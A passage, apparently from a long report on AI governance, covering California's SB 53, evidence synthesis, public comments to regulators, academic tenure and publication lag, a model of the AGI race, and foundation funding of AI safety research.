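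The working group drew a lesson about costs from the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change. The review put the long-term cost of inaction at 5% to 20% of world output a year and the cost of cutting emissions at about 1%. The comparison supports acting on projections, but climate scientists were projecting a physical process they understood fairly well, and no one has a comparable model of how an AI system might escape human control.

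Like Casper and colleagues, the working group recommended disclosure, incident reporting, outside assessment and whistleblower protection. It relied partly on an index that scored 14 developers on how much they told the public in 2024. The developers averaged 31% for what they disclosed about how they reduce risks and 15% for what they disclosed about the effects of their models after release.

Bommasani and colleagues also described in the California report how rules of this kind fail. Doctors and companies often don't report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. New York let firms decide whether a rule on AI applied to them, and few complied. A rule meant to collect evidence could therefore lead regulators to mistake a lack of reports for a lack of harm.

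California then turned much of this advice into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill, SB 53, as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations, and as narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to:

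- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

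The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying $1 billion of property, in a single incident. MIT's survey of experts used a far higher threshold of a million deaths. The definition excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from sources other than foundation models. California has written a version of Stanford's marginal-risk test into law, with a baseline that doesn't move when companies release new models.

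SB 53 departs from the academics' advice in several ways. The working group warned against using general measures of company size because a small firm can build a dangerous model, but the law assigns the main duties based on revenue. The group also wanted much of the information to be public, but incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in January 2027. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't have to hire any.

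An analysis for the California Legislature lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internal use confidential. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be 0.2% of that revenue. The law will probably produce useful evidence from companies that intend to comply, but less from those that want to conceal information.

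### Who sums up the evidence

Evidence also has to be summarised, since a minister can't read thousands of papers that contradict one another. The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt by academics to do this. For the 2025 edition, Bengio led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The experts had full control of the content. Because AI research moves faster than journals can publish, they included work that had not been peer-reviewed, and judged sources by their originality, influence and openness about methods and opposing views.

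The 2025 edition found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy breaches. The evidence was growing but incomplete for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The argument about waiting matters mostly for this second group, since regulators can act on scams without settling it. The 2026 edition still described the biological danger as uncertain.

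Evidence of a risk can also appear at the same time as the harm, as it did with hacking in late 2026. Waiting was not disastrous in that case because familiar precautions still worked against most of the attacks.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls the international report the best summary available but distinguishes summarizing from building consensus, which would mean trying to get experts to agree on questions such as compute thresholds rather than recording that they disagree. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, build consensus through a standing working group, debates and surveys. The proposal follows the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors meet repeatedly and use fixed terms for how likely something is.

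Bommasani acknowledges two weaknesses in the proposal. First, AI companies pay for much of NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend. Second, critics of the climate panel say its search for agreement favours outcomes with firm numbers and may play down extreme ones. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a consensus process could cover those risks least.

### What people send to regulators

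Much of the evidence that reaches American regulators comes in public comments. When a federal agency considers a rule or asks for information, it opens a file called a docket, and anyone can submit comments to it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, examined what commenters cited in 40 AI dockets from ten agencies.

The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, campaign letters and anything under two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations, and it found between 81% and 90% of those in a sample that people had labelled. They then sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter after adjusting for the length of each comment.

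University commenters cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and about eight times as many research articles. The differences for other kinds of source were small enough to be due to chance. Civil society groups cited more of every kind. Businesses mostly cited websites, while the trade associations that often represent them relied more on laws and government documents.

Tran and colleagues asked whether comments help companies "capture" regulators, meaning bend rules in their favour. Earlier scholars had suggested that firms might do this by submitting more technical material than others could match. The team found little sign of capture in comments alone, though they note that companies have great advantages in lobbying, the press and congressional hearings. They also think that businesses' sparse citations fit poorly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. This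 criticism goes a little far, because the study didn't check whether the businesses making those calls were the ones citing little.

Counting citations can't rule out capture through comments either. As the Bing Chat case shows, a company's main advantage may be its unpublished knowledge, and a comment that leaves this out will have few citations. The researchers did not examine whether the sources supported the claims, or whether agencies changed anything in response. They cite an earlier study of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

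About 40% of the research that universities cited came from their own institution, compared with 16% for businesses. Specialists normally cite their own work, but an official who relied on such comments would see a narrower range of findings than the long reference lists suggest. Preprints made up 42% of all the research cited, so much of this evidence reached the government before peer review.

### What is still in dispute

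Both groups of academics want governments to require disclosure, make outside testing easier and collect incident reports, and neither wants to wait for proof of harm. Both accept that a burdensome limit on developers needs a stronger justification than a reporting duty does. They disagree about how much stronger that justification has to be when the harm might be impossible to undo.

As an invented example, suppose a licensing system would cost $2 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. If *p* is the yearly chance without licences, the system prevents an expected loss of *p* × $500 billion a year, so it is worth its cost when *p* is above 0.4%. Two people who had read the same studies would still disagree about introducing licences if one put the chance at 1% and the other at 0.1%.

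Under the standard that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024, supporters of licensing would first have to produce strong evidence that the risk is high enough. For a disaster with no precedent, that evidence may not exist until it is too late. But a government that could act without such evidence could use a frightening enough scenario to justify almost any restriction. The 2024 blueprint was supposed to avoid this impasse by deciding the response in advance, but neither its authors nor their critics specified which test result or incident should lead to a licence, a pause or a ban.

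## Careers, journals and disciplines

Working out which test result should lead to a licence or a ban would require a computer scientist to design the test, a lawyer to write the rule and an economist to estimate its cost. The work could take years, and the three would struggle to find a journal that all their departments respect. A young academic without a permanent post therefore has good reason to choose an easier question.

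### Six years to tenure

Tenure is a permanent academic post that a university can end only for serious reasons, such as fraud. In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, the political scientist Munger writes that a new professor in the American system works towards tenure for six to eight years, after a doctorate of about six. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that 85% of the academics in its sample reached tenure between 6 and 14 years after finishing the doctorate. Senior colleagues judge candidates largely on their publications, and usually give the most weight to articles in the discipline's leading journals.

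Someone who became an assistant professor in September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release, will face a tenure decision around 2029. By then a paper on what GPT-4 can do will be mostly of historical interest, but one on who should pay when software causes harm may still be useful. The safest choice is to study a question general enough to stay relevant after current models are replaced, and to write it up in a form that reviewers in the discipline already recognise.

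This applies more strongly in some fields than in others. Leading economics journals once accepted papers within six to nine months, but an older study by the MIT economist Ellison found that the process had grown to about two years. The American Economic Association reports that publication in economics still takes nearly twice as long as in comparable social sciences. An economist who has six years and expects two years of review must submit by the end of the fourth year, and so must choose a question well before then. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which decide within months, so testing a current model is less risky for them.

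Most of the evidence that tenure affects which questions academics study is indirect. Munger says many academics privately admit that they barely read, because reading doesn't count towards tenure and they can't spare the time from writing. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that the tenure decision affects more than where academics submit their papers.

### Short contracts

Researchers on fixed-term contracts have even less time. A 12-month post such as CSER's on AI and biosecurity is long enough for a preprint or a policy brief, but probably not for a journal article.

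Many researchers also have to raise their own money. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, funds about 19% of the applications it receives, according to The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*. At that rate, researchers write about five applications for each grant they win, and they need recent papers to support each application.

Fixed-term researchers can move to a new subject faster than a professor seeking tenure, but may not be able to stay with it. Their next job may also depend more on a funder than on a committee of philosophers or economists. This arrangement let staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute work on subjects that few departments wanted, but left them without a department to return to when the institute closed.

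### From preprint to publication

Three papers from earlier in this history took five to eighteen months to go from first public version to a journal or conference.

| Paper | First public version | Formal publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's AI Risk Repository | 14 August 2024 | *Patterns*, 30 March 2026 | 19½ months |
| Stanford and Princeton on marginal risk | 27 February 2024 | ICML conference, 21–27 July 2024 | Nearly 5 months |
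| The proposal for evidence-based AI policy | September 2024 | *Science*, 31 July 2025 | About 10 months |

The delays include time the researchers spent improving their work. Slattery and colleagues more than doubled the number of entries in the Repository between the first version and the one in *Patterns*.

The preprint on marginal risk appeared just after the US Commerce Department published more than 50 questions about open-weight models. If Kapoor and colleagues had waited for the conference in July, they would have missed the consultation. One example needed updating in those five months, from Llama 2 in the preprint's abstract to Llama 3 in *Position*, the conference version (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024).

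*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* a month after California's working group had published its own report on the subject. Stanford Law School's website lists the 2024 version under "Blog Postings" and the three-page *Science* version under "Journal Article". A committee that counts articles would credit the authors only for the *Science* version, although the 2024 version had already started the debate. Casper and colleagues published their reply in a blog-post track run by ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

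Preprints and blog posts solve most of the problem for officials, who can read the work as soon as it is posted, but help tenure candidates much less.

### Papers about old models

Much academic work on AI is out of date by the time it appears. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) gives the example of an Oxford study that found AI often gave people wrong health advice. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but when the article came out, ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2.

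Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) at MIT FutureTech, the group behind the Risk Repository, looked for the same lag across all of science in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*. They started with 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and 522,248 papers that cite them. They used a language model to classify 1.4 million citations, based on the surrounding text, by whether the researchers had only mentioned a model, used it, or trained it further. They then corrected the totals for the classifier's errors. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (March 2026) presented the work to a wider audience.

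The share of papers that used or adapted a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. On average, these models had come out 3.3 years before the paper in linguistics and chemistry, and 6 years before it in physics. In 2015 the average model scientists used was 5.4 times larger than the average new one, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one scientists used.

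Slow journals can explain only part of the six-year lag. If a physics paper took as long to publish as the Risk Repository, more than four years would remain. Trišović and colleagues suspect that large models cost too much and are too hard to run. Journals don't seem to discourage their use. Since 2020, papers using a model ten times larger have tended to appear in journals with a somewhat higher impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal. But this may be because rich laboratories find it easier both to run large models and to get into good journals.

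The study is also only loosely related to AI governance. Image-analysis models made up 62% of the use it found. A biologist may not need the latest model to count cells, but a researcher does need it to study whether AI can help a novice make a pathogen.

Gringras and Salahshoor come closer to that kind of research in *Frontier Lag* (2026). They examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and ranked the models on an index that sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, and this gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

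The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers did not give their test dates, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, though those papers may be more careful work than the rest.

This gap already existed when the models were tested, and any delay in publication widened it. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why researchers chose the models they did. They also warn that a result from an old model isn't necessarily wrong, since a newer one might fail in the same way. More seriously, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. An official who reads that "AI" can't do something dangerous may not notice that the researchers tested a cheap model from two years earlier.

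### One race, four disciplines

Academic training also affects how researchers frame a question. For example, many people fear that AI companies will neglect safety because they are racing one another. Economists tend to turn this into a model of incentives.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, imagine firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build AGI, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. A catastrophe would hurt every firm, including those that stayed out of the race.

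A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a firm might still join. Suppose it would gain 100 by building AGI first and safely, and would lose 200 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, even winning is worth −20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200).

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 0% | 0 |
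| The firm stays out while three rivals race | 40% | −80 |
| The firm joins, with a one in four chance of winning | 40% | −65 |
| The firm joins, and its entry makes the race riskier | 45% | −76 |

The firm does better by joining the race than by staying out, even if joining adds to the danger. All four firms would be better off if none of them raced. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda says they would continue "because other firms are racing."

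In the full model, firms also choose how much to spend on safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger part of its share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it reduces the risk only when there are fewer firms than that critical number, because they then use enough of the extra resources on safety. With more firms, it increases the risk. Limits on computing power, which Sastry and colleagues discuss, could therefore increase the risk in a market with only a few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that mergers, binding promises to go slower, or a cautious public AI project could help in some circumstances.

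The model helps explain why an AI company might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that also bound its rivals would let it slow down without losing.

But the results depend on the assumptions. In an earlier model of a dangerous race, Polborn (2025) found that additional competitors made everyone less reckless. The two models share an author, yet they could support opposite decisions by a government considering whether to allow two AI companies to merge. Neither can be used to estimate how much a billion dollars would improve safety.

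In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, another economist, Jones (2025), treats the danger as something people would pay to avoid. At the usual American value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. The calculation requires an estimate of that risk, which economics can't supply.

A lawyer studying the same race might ask who has to pay for an accident, or whether competition law lets companies agree to slow down. A computer scientist would be more likely to build a test that shows whether a company has cut corners. Political scientists often look for precedents. For instance, the papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider how AGI could affect the nuclear balance and discuss traditional arms control.

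The law professor Gus Hurwitz thinks the choice of discipline shapes opinions before any research begins. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Hurwitz and Chilson 2025), Hurwitz argues that people interested in technology go to law school mainly because they think technology causes harm that law can fix, while people who believe in technology study engineering. This is an impression from someone who doubts that AI needs its own policy, and Hurwitz offers no figures. But it is plausible, and something similar is probably true of people who apply for jobs at a centre for existential risk.

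### Work that falls between journals

A study of whether companies' published safety frameworks predict how safely their models behave would interest regulators, but it might do little to help a researcher get tenure. A reviewer for a computer science conference might object that it contains no new method, and a law review editor that it makes no legal argument. An economist would probably find a sample of about a dozen companies too small.

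Bommasani writes that AI researchers give surveys of existing research less prestige than new findings, and that the NeurIPS call for papers doesn't mention surveys, although the conference has published several. NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet researchers still knew very little about basic matters such as what people use foundation models for.

Researchers may also get little credit for repeating an old test on a new model, because the method is no longer original. Gringras and Salahshoor left such retesting to others. But only retesting can show whether reassuring results still hold, such as those from early trials of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks.

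*Science* and *Patterns* both published work that crossed disciplines and would have been hard to place in an ordinary disciplinary journal. But *Science* has room for few papers on AI policy, and the paper it published had 20 authors, including some of the best-known people in the field.

### Attempts to change the rewards

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has tried to bring more social scientists into the field. Its *Call for Applications* (2026) describes a new programme that planned to train 15 to 20 fellows, who needed no previous knowledge of AI. They would attend monthly online sessions, develop research proposals in small groups, and meet in Oxford in October 2026. Afterwards they could compete for small research grants and for "course buyouts", which pay a university to release someone from teaching.

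The initiative says political scientists are largely absent from policy debates on AI, although many study relevant subjects such as international inspections and the politics of regulation. The programme gives them knowledge, contacts and perhaps some time, but it can't make their departments value the resulting papers. It may therefore work best for those with tenure.

Computer scientists who write about policy can now get a conference publication that their colleagues recognise. ICML accepted the marginal-risk paper as a position paper, a format for arguments, and Bommasani used the same format at NeurIPS to call for a consensus process. Economists and lawyers gain less, because conference papers count for less in their fields.

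Journals could also publish faster. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2024), in *Publishing Economics*, attribute much of the publication delay in economics to authors who are slow to revise. They suggest setting deadlines for authors and referees, letting a second journal reuse the first one's referee reports, and accepting or rejecting papers without asking for revisions.

AI might take over some of the reviewing. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o assess papers from two finance conferences in 2024. Papers that it scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top finance journal within two years, even after allowing for the authors' reputations. Only its judgements of correctness and clarity helped predict publication, while those of originality and importance did not. GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

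Both models are old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. If the division holds, AI could shorten the technical check, but people would still have to decide what matters. A discipline's habits influence that decision most, so faster reviewing alone wouldn't help work that falls between journals.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist of what to disclose about tests of AI, including the exact model and the date of testing. They also want funders to pay for access to models and to require this disclosure in return.

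A few academics have decided to work outside universities. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, announced in September that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute near San Francisco. It is independent of any university or company and plans to begin its first full research semester in January 2027. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute's researchers will hold seminars like those of a mathematics department, but will skip peer review when necessary and publish lecture notes or blog posts.

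Tsimerman says the institute isn't interested in credit and would be happy if someone else solved the problem first. Giving up credit is easier for a Fields medallist than for a new PhD who may later want a university job. Skipping peer review is also less risky in mathematics, where other experts can check a proof, than in research on company behaviour, where readers often have to trust the researcher's data.

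### Competition with companies

In late July 2026, less than two months before the new institute's announcement, Be Giant published an article about why Tsimerman was joining OpenAI. Companies can offer researchers higher pay than universities and better access to the most advanced models.

According to MIT Sloan, by 2023 companies were producing 96% of each year's largest AI models and 91% of the leading benchmarks, and their models were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. Pharmaceutical research, by contrast, is split roughly evenly between companies and universities. These figures don't measure how many governance researchers have changed jobs. But a researcher who wants to study a model before its release may have to work for its developer, which can then decide what they publish.

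People can also hold posts at a university and an AI company at the same time, as Google DeepMind's visiting fellow at Oxford does. Some of the Stanford professors who called for evidence-based policy had co-founded AI companies. People with such ties may bring knowledge that outsiders lack, along with a stake in how governments regulate the industry.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think universities should stop trying to compete at the technological frontier and instead judge the quality of research, track where findings come from and act as a counterweight to private interests. This role suits governance centres well because much of their work is already assessment. However, the centres can't properly assess a model if its developer won't let them examine it, and they need staff who understand the technology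 well enough to work for the developer instead.

### What slow review and tenure protect

UCLA law professor Julia Powles told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because the only checks on AI development are internal to the companies. This overstates the case, since government institutes also test models, but companies have an obvious reason to present their own results favourably. A court may find a peer-reviewed study of last year's model more useful than an unreviewed claim about this year's.

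Slow publication can also improve a paper. The evidence-based proposal was more careful in *Science* than in its first version, but critics had already challenged that version in public, so formal review may not be the reason. In economics, Hadavand and colleagues found that papers that went through more rounds of revision were cited more, but that longer delays brought no further benefit.

Munger defends universities because they are slow. Academics have measured democracy, economic growth and American voters' opinions in the same way for decades, which few companies would have a reason to do. Future researchers may need similar records to tell whether AI has changed how people work or vote, and nobody can collect data for 2026 once the year has passed.

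Tenure makes this kind of patience possible. Munger points out that professors lose their jobs for committing fraud, but not for running an experiment that finds nothing. Tenure also protects people whose conclusions offend colleagues, companies or donors. Cremer says that senior scholars tried to stop *Democratising Risk*, and a tenured professor could have ignored them with little risk of losing a salary.

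But academics get this protection only after the years in which they most need their discipline's approval, and by then they may have built a career on safer questions. Researchers on one- to three-year contracts, who do much of the centres' work on frontier AI, don't have it.

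## Money from foundations

Researchers on short contracts depend on whoever will fund the next one. For work on catastrophic AI risk, the funder has often been one foundation, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of the grants.

### How a foundation steers research

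A foundation can change what academics study without telling them what to conclude, by choosing which subjects and people to fund, how long the funding lasts, and whether to renew it.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work on technical AI governance, government policy, company policy, international agreements, law, and how very powerful AI might arrive and cause harm. It ruled out governance research that was unlikely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A law professor could therefore ask for money to study who should pay for the damage from an AI-assisted epidemic, but had little reason to propose a study of tenants wrongly rejected by screening software.

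Applicants began with a form, on which the foundation suggested spending no more than an hour. Staff looked first at whether the project could plausibly make a catastrophe less likely or less severe, and at the applicant's record and judgement. They told applicants that knowing the foundation's general view of AI would probably help, but expected many strong applicants to disagree with it. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, after which the foundation would consider renewing it.

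None of these rules is unusual, but a researcher who hopes for a renewal in two years has a good reason to pick a question the foundation will still care about then. After the deadline, the foundation moved staff from this call to finding gaps in the field themselves. This gives the foundation more say over the research questions, which applicants propose in an open call.

Paying for students has longer-lasting effects. A professor may drop a subject when the money stops, but former students can carry it to other universities and train others there. When Open Philanthropy gave the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang $1.5 million in 2021, it hoped partly to "build a pipeline for younger researchers", according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, a copy of the foundation's record. The record for another grant, *David Krueger*, gives the same reason for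 spending $200,000 on computers for Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge.

### The main university grants

Open Philanthropy's largest grants to the universities discussed so far went to Neil Thompson's group at MIT. The first was small, at $275,344 in November 2020 according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research*, and Open Philanthropy later doubled it. The table shows the final amount, with dates and lengths where the funder gave them.

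| Recipient | Date and length | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | March 2025, 4 years | £4,251,555 ($5,423,018) | A programme in technical AI governance | Good Ventures |
| Neil Thompson, MIT | November 2020 | $550,688 | Trends and impacts of AI and computing | Open Philanthropy |
| Neil Thompson, MIT | March 2022, 4 years | $13,277,348 | The same, with new staff and a larger lab | Good Ventures |
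| Neil Thompson, MIT | July 2023, 4 years | $2,911,324 | The same subject | Good Ventures |
| Neil Thompson, MIT | 2025 | $3,600,000 | The same subject | Open Philanthropy |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | May 2017, 4 years | $1,337,600 | Liang's research | Open Philanthropy |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | 2021, 3 years | $1,500,000 | AI safety and alignment | Longterm Wiki |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | — | $2,937,000 | A test of AI agents' hacking abilities | Open Philanthropy |
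| Tatsunori Hashimoto, Stanford | 2 years | $880,000 | A test of how well AI thinks up research projects | Longterm Wiki |
| David Krueger, Cambridge | 4 years | $250,000 | Machine-learning research | Open Philanthropy |
| Arvind Narayanan, Princeton | — | $863,143 | A test of AI's ability to do AI research | Open Philanthropy |

Thompson's four grants total about $20.3 million. The first paid for studies of how better algorithms affect economic growth, how much computing power machine learning uses and what large projects cost. Thompson used the second to launch FutureTech, according to MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*. FutureTech later built the AI Risk Repository. The 2023 and 2025 grants both came before the four-year 2022 grant ended, so the group could plan much further ahead than a centre that hires people for 12 months, but it has relied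 heavily on one donor for six years.

The same donor matters less at Stanford, which could still have a large AI programme without the foundation's support. Liang's 2021 grant came to $500,000 a year, less than 1% of HAI's income at the time.

Krueger's $250,000 comes to $62,500 a year, which might not cover the full cost of one postdoctoral researcher. The foundation gave far more to ERA, whose summer fellowship brings researchers to Cambridge from outside the university. It gave about $1 million in January 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance*, and later gave $2.3 million for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance, according to Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*.

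Harvard's Berkman Klein Center benefited indirectly from a $140,000 grant that the foundation made in May 2025 to a separate organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, for a three-day conference on artificial general intelligence. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* lists a student AI safety group as the organiser, working with Berkman Klein. A fairly small grant can thus bring a subject to a centre that did not specialise in it.

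### What the Oxford grant can buy

The Oxford grant is for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Spread evenly, it comes to £1.06 million a year. Suppose seven students start every autumn, as in 2025, and each takes four years and costs £45,000 a year in fees, living costs and research expenses. The £45,000 is an assumption, and the true figure would depend partly on how many students pay overseas fees.

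| Year of the grant | Students | Cost of students | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | £315,000 | £748,000 |
| 2 | 14 | £630,000 | £433,000 |
| 3 | 21 | £945,000 | £118,000 |
| 4 | 28 | £1,260,000 | −£197,000 |

If each postdoctoral researcher costs £90,000 including overheads, the initiative could afford eight in the first year but only one in the third. In the fourth year, it would need savings just to pay its students. When the grant ended, 21 students would still be working on their doctorates, and supporting them until they finished would cost another £1.9 million. The grant could cover an intake of four students a year, and those who enter through an existing training centre may bring other funding. With an intake of seven, the initiative would need to know about a renewal well before 2029, so the foundation could influence its plans by taking a long time to decide.

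### Programmes with other priorities

Coefficient Giving funds work on other topics as well as catastrophe. In 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million for research and policy work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). It also has an open call for projects that bring people into work on advanced AI risks, with grants averaging around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*.

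Other donors have chosen narrower subjects. The Astralis Foundation set aside about $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* promised a final decision within eight weeks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invites universities and other non-profits to study the risks of many AI systems interacting. Companies can join as partners but not lead. Donors can also draw researchers to subjects that most lists of AI risks leave out.

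Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also pays academics to work on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which helped CSER offer its director a five-year post, lists policy advocacy among its main activities and funds projects that further its mission. A centre that takes its money may find it harder to look neutral about a pause in AI development, even if the institute never interferes.

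Humanity AI is the largest programme funding work on AI's present harms and the public interest. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised it $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Its first grants, in May 2026, totalled $8 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, to study AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Pulitzer Center, to help journalists report on AI. Another $3 million went to a project that holds community discussions in public libraries about how AI is used.

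None of the recipients it names is a university. In September, Humanity AI (2026) announced a second call, which offers $10 million to American non-profits for community-led projects on education, work or the arts. A sociologist who studies welfare algorithms at Oxford could not apply, and one at an American university would need a community to lead the project. Much of this money pays for organising, journalism and advocacy, so it may do little to balance the funding for research on catastrophic risks inside universities.

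### $160 million for a non-profit

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before to research how to align advanced AI with human interests. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs.

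The full sum is almost 30 times the Oxford grant and nearly five times the total of the university grants in the table. But the comparison exaggerates the difference in priority, because Resolution must buy a lot of computing power and plans to pay salaries well above academic norms, whereas a political scientist mostly needs a salary and time. Universities have also received very large grants. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico investigation.

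Slowness is a bigger disadvantage for universities. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The foundation took 12 days to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's new mathematical institute. At Oxford, by contrast, FHI had trouble obtaining a small grant that everyone had already approved.

Coefficient Giving is expanding its funding quickly because the head of its AI safety grantmaking thinks AI that transforms the world could arrive within a few years, according to the foundation's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A funder with that view has less reason to pay for a doctorate that ends in 2029. The foundation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It has promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood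 Research and $68 million over three to Epoch AI, neither of which is part of a university. University centres could get a smaller share of the total even if their funding grows.

### Did donors make extreme risk respectable?

Critics say a few rich donors turned a fringe worry into an academic subject by paying for it. The Washington Post investigated this on American campuses in July 2023. Its article, republished by the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work against rogue AI. Student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus as much as $100,000 for their groups' expenses. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half. At Stanford, the foundation had given Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards more than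 $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, told the newspaper that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and others argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as algorithms that discriminate against mortgage applicants. Edwards, who had taken the foundation's money, worried about standards. Much of the debate took place in online forums, where authors revised their posts in response to comments without needing an expert reviewer's approval.

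In Washington, Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying, through a non-profit called Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation publishes many of its grants, so Fortune (2023) went too far in calling this influence covert, but a senator's constituents would have had trouble learning who paid the senator's AI adviser. The same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) linked several new policy groups to effective altruism and named Moskovitz as one of their funders.

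Politico also described close links between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the first MIT grant for the foundation, sat on Anthropic's board. The foundation said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and Moskovitz promised to put any profits from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

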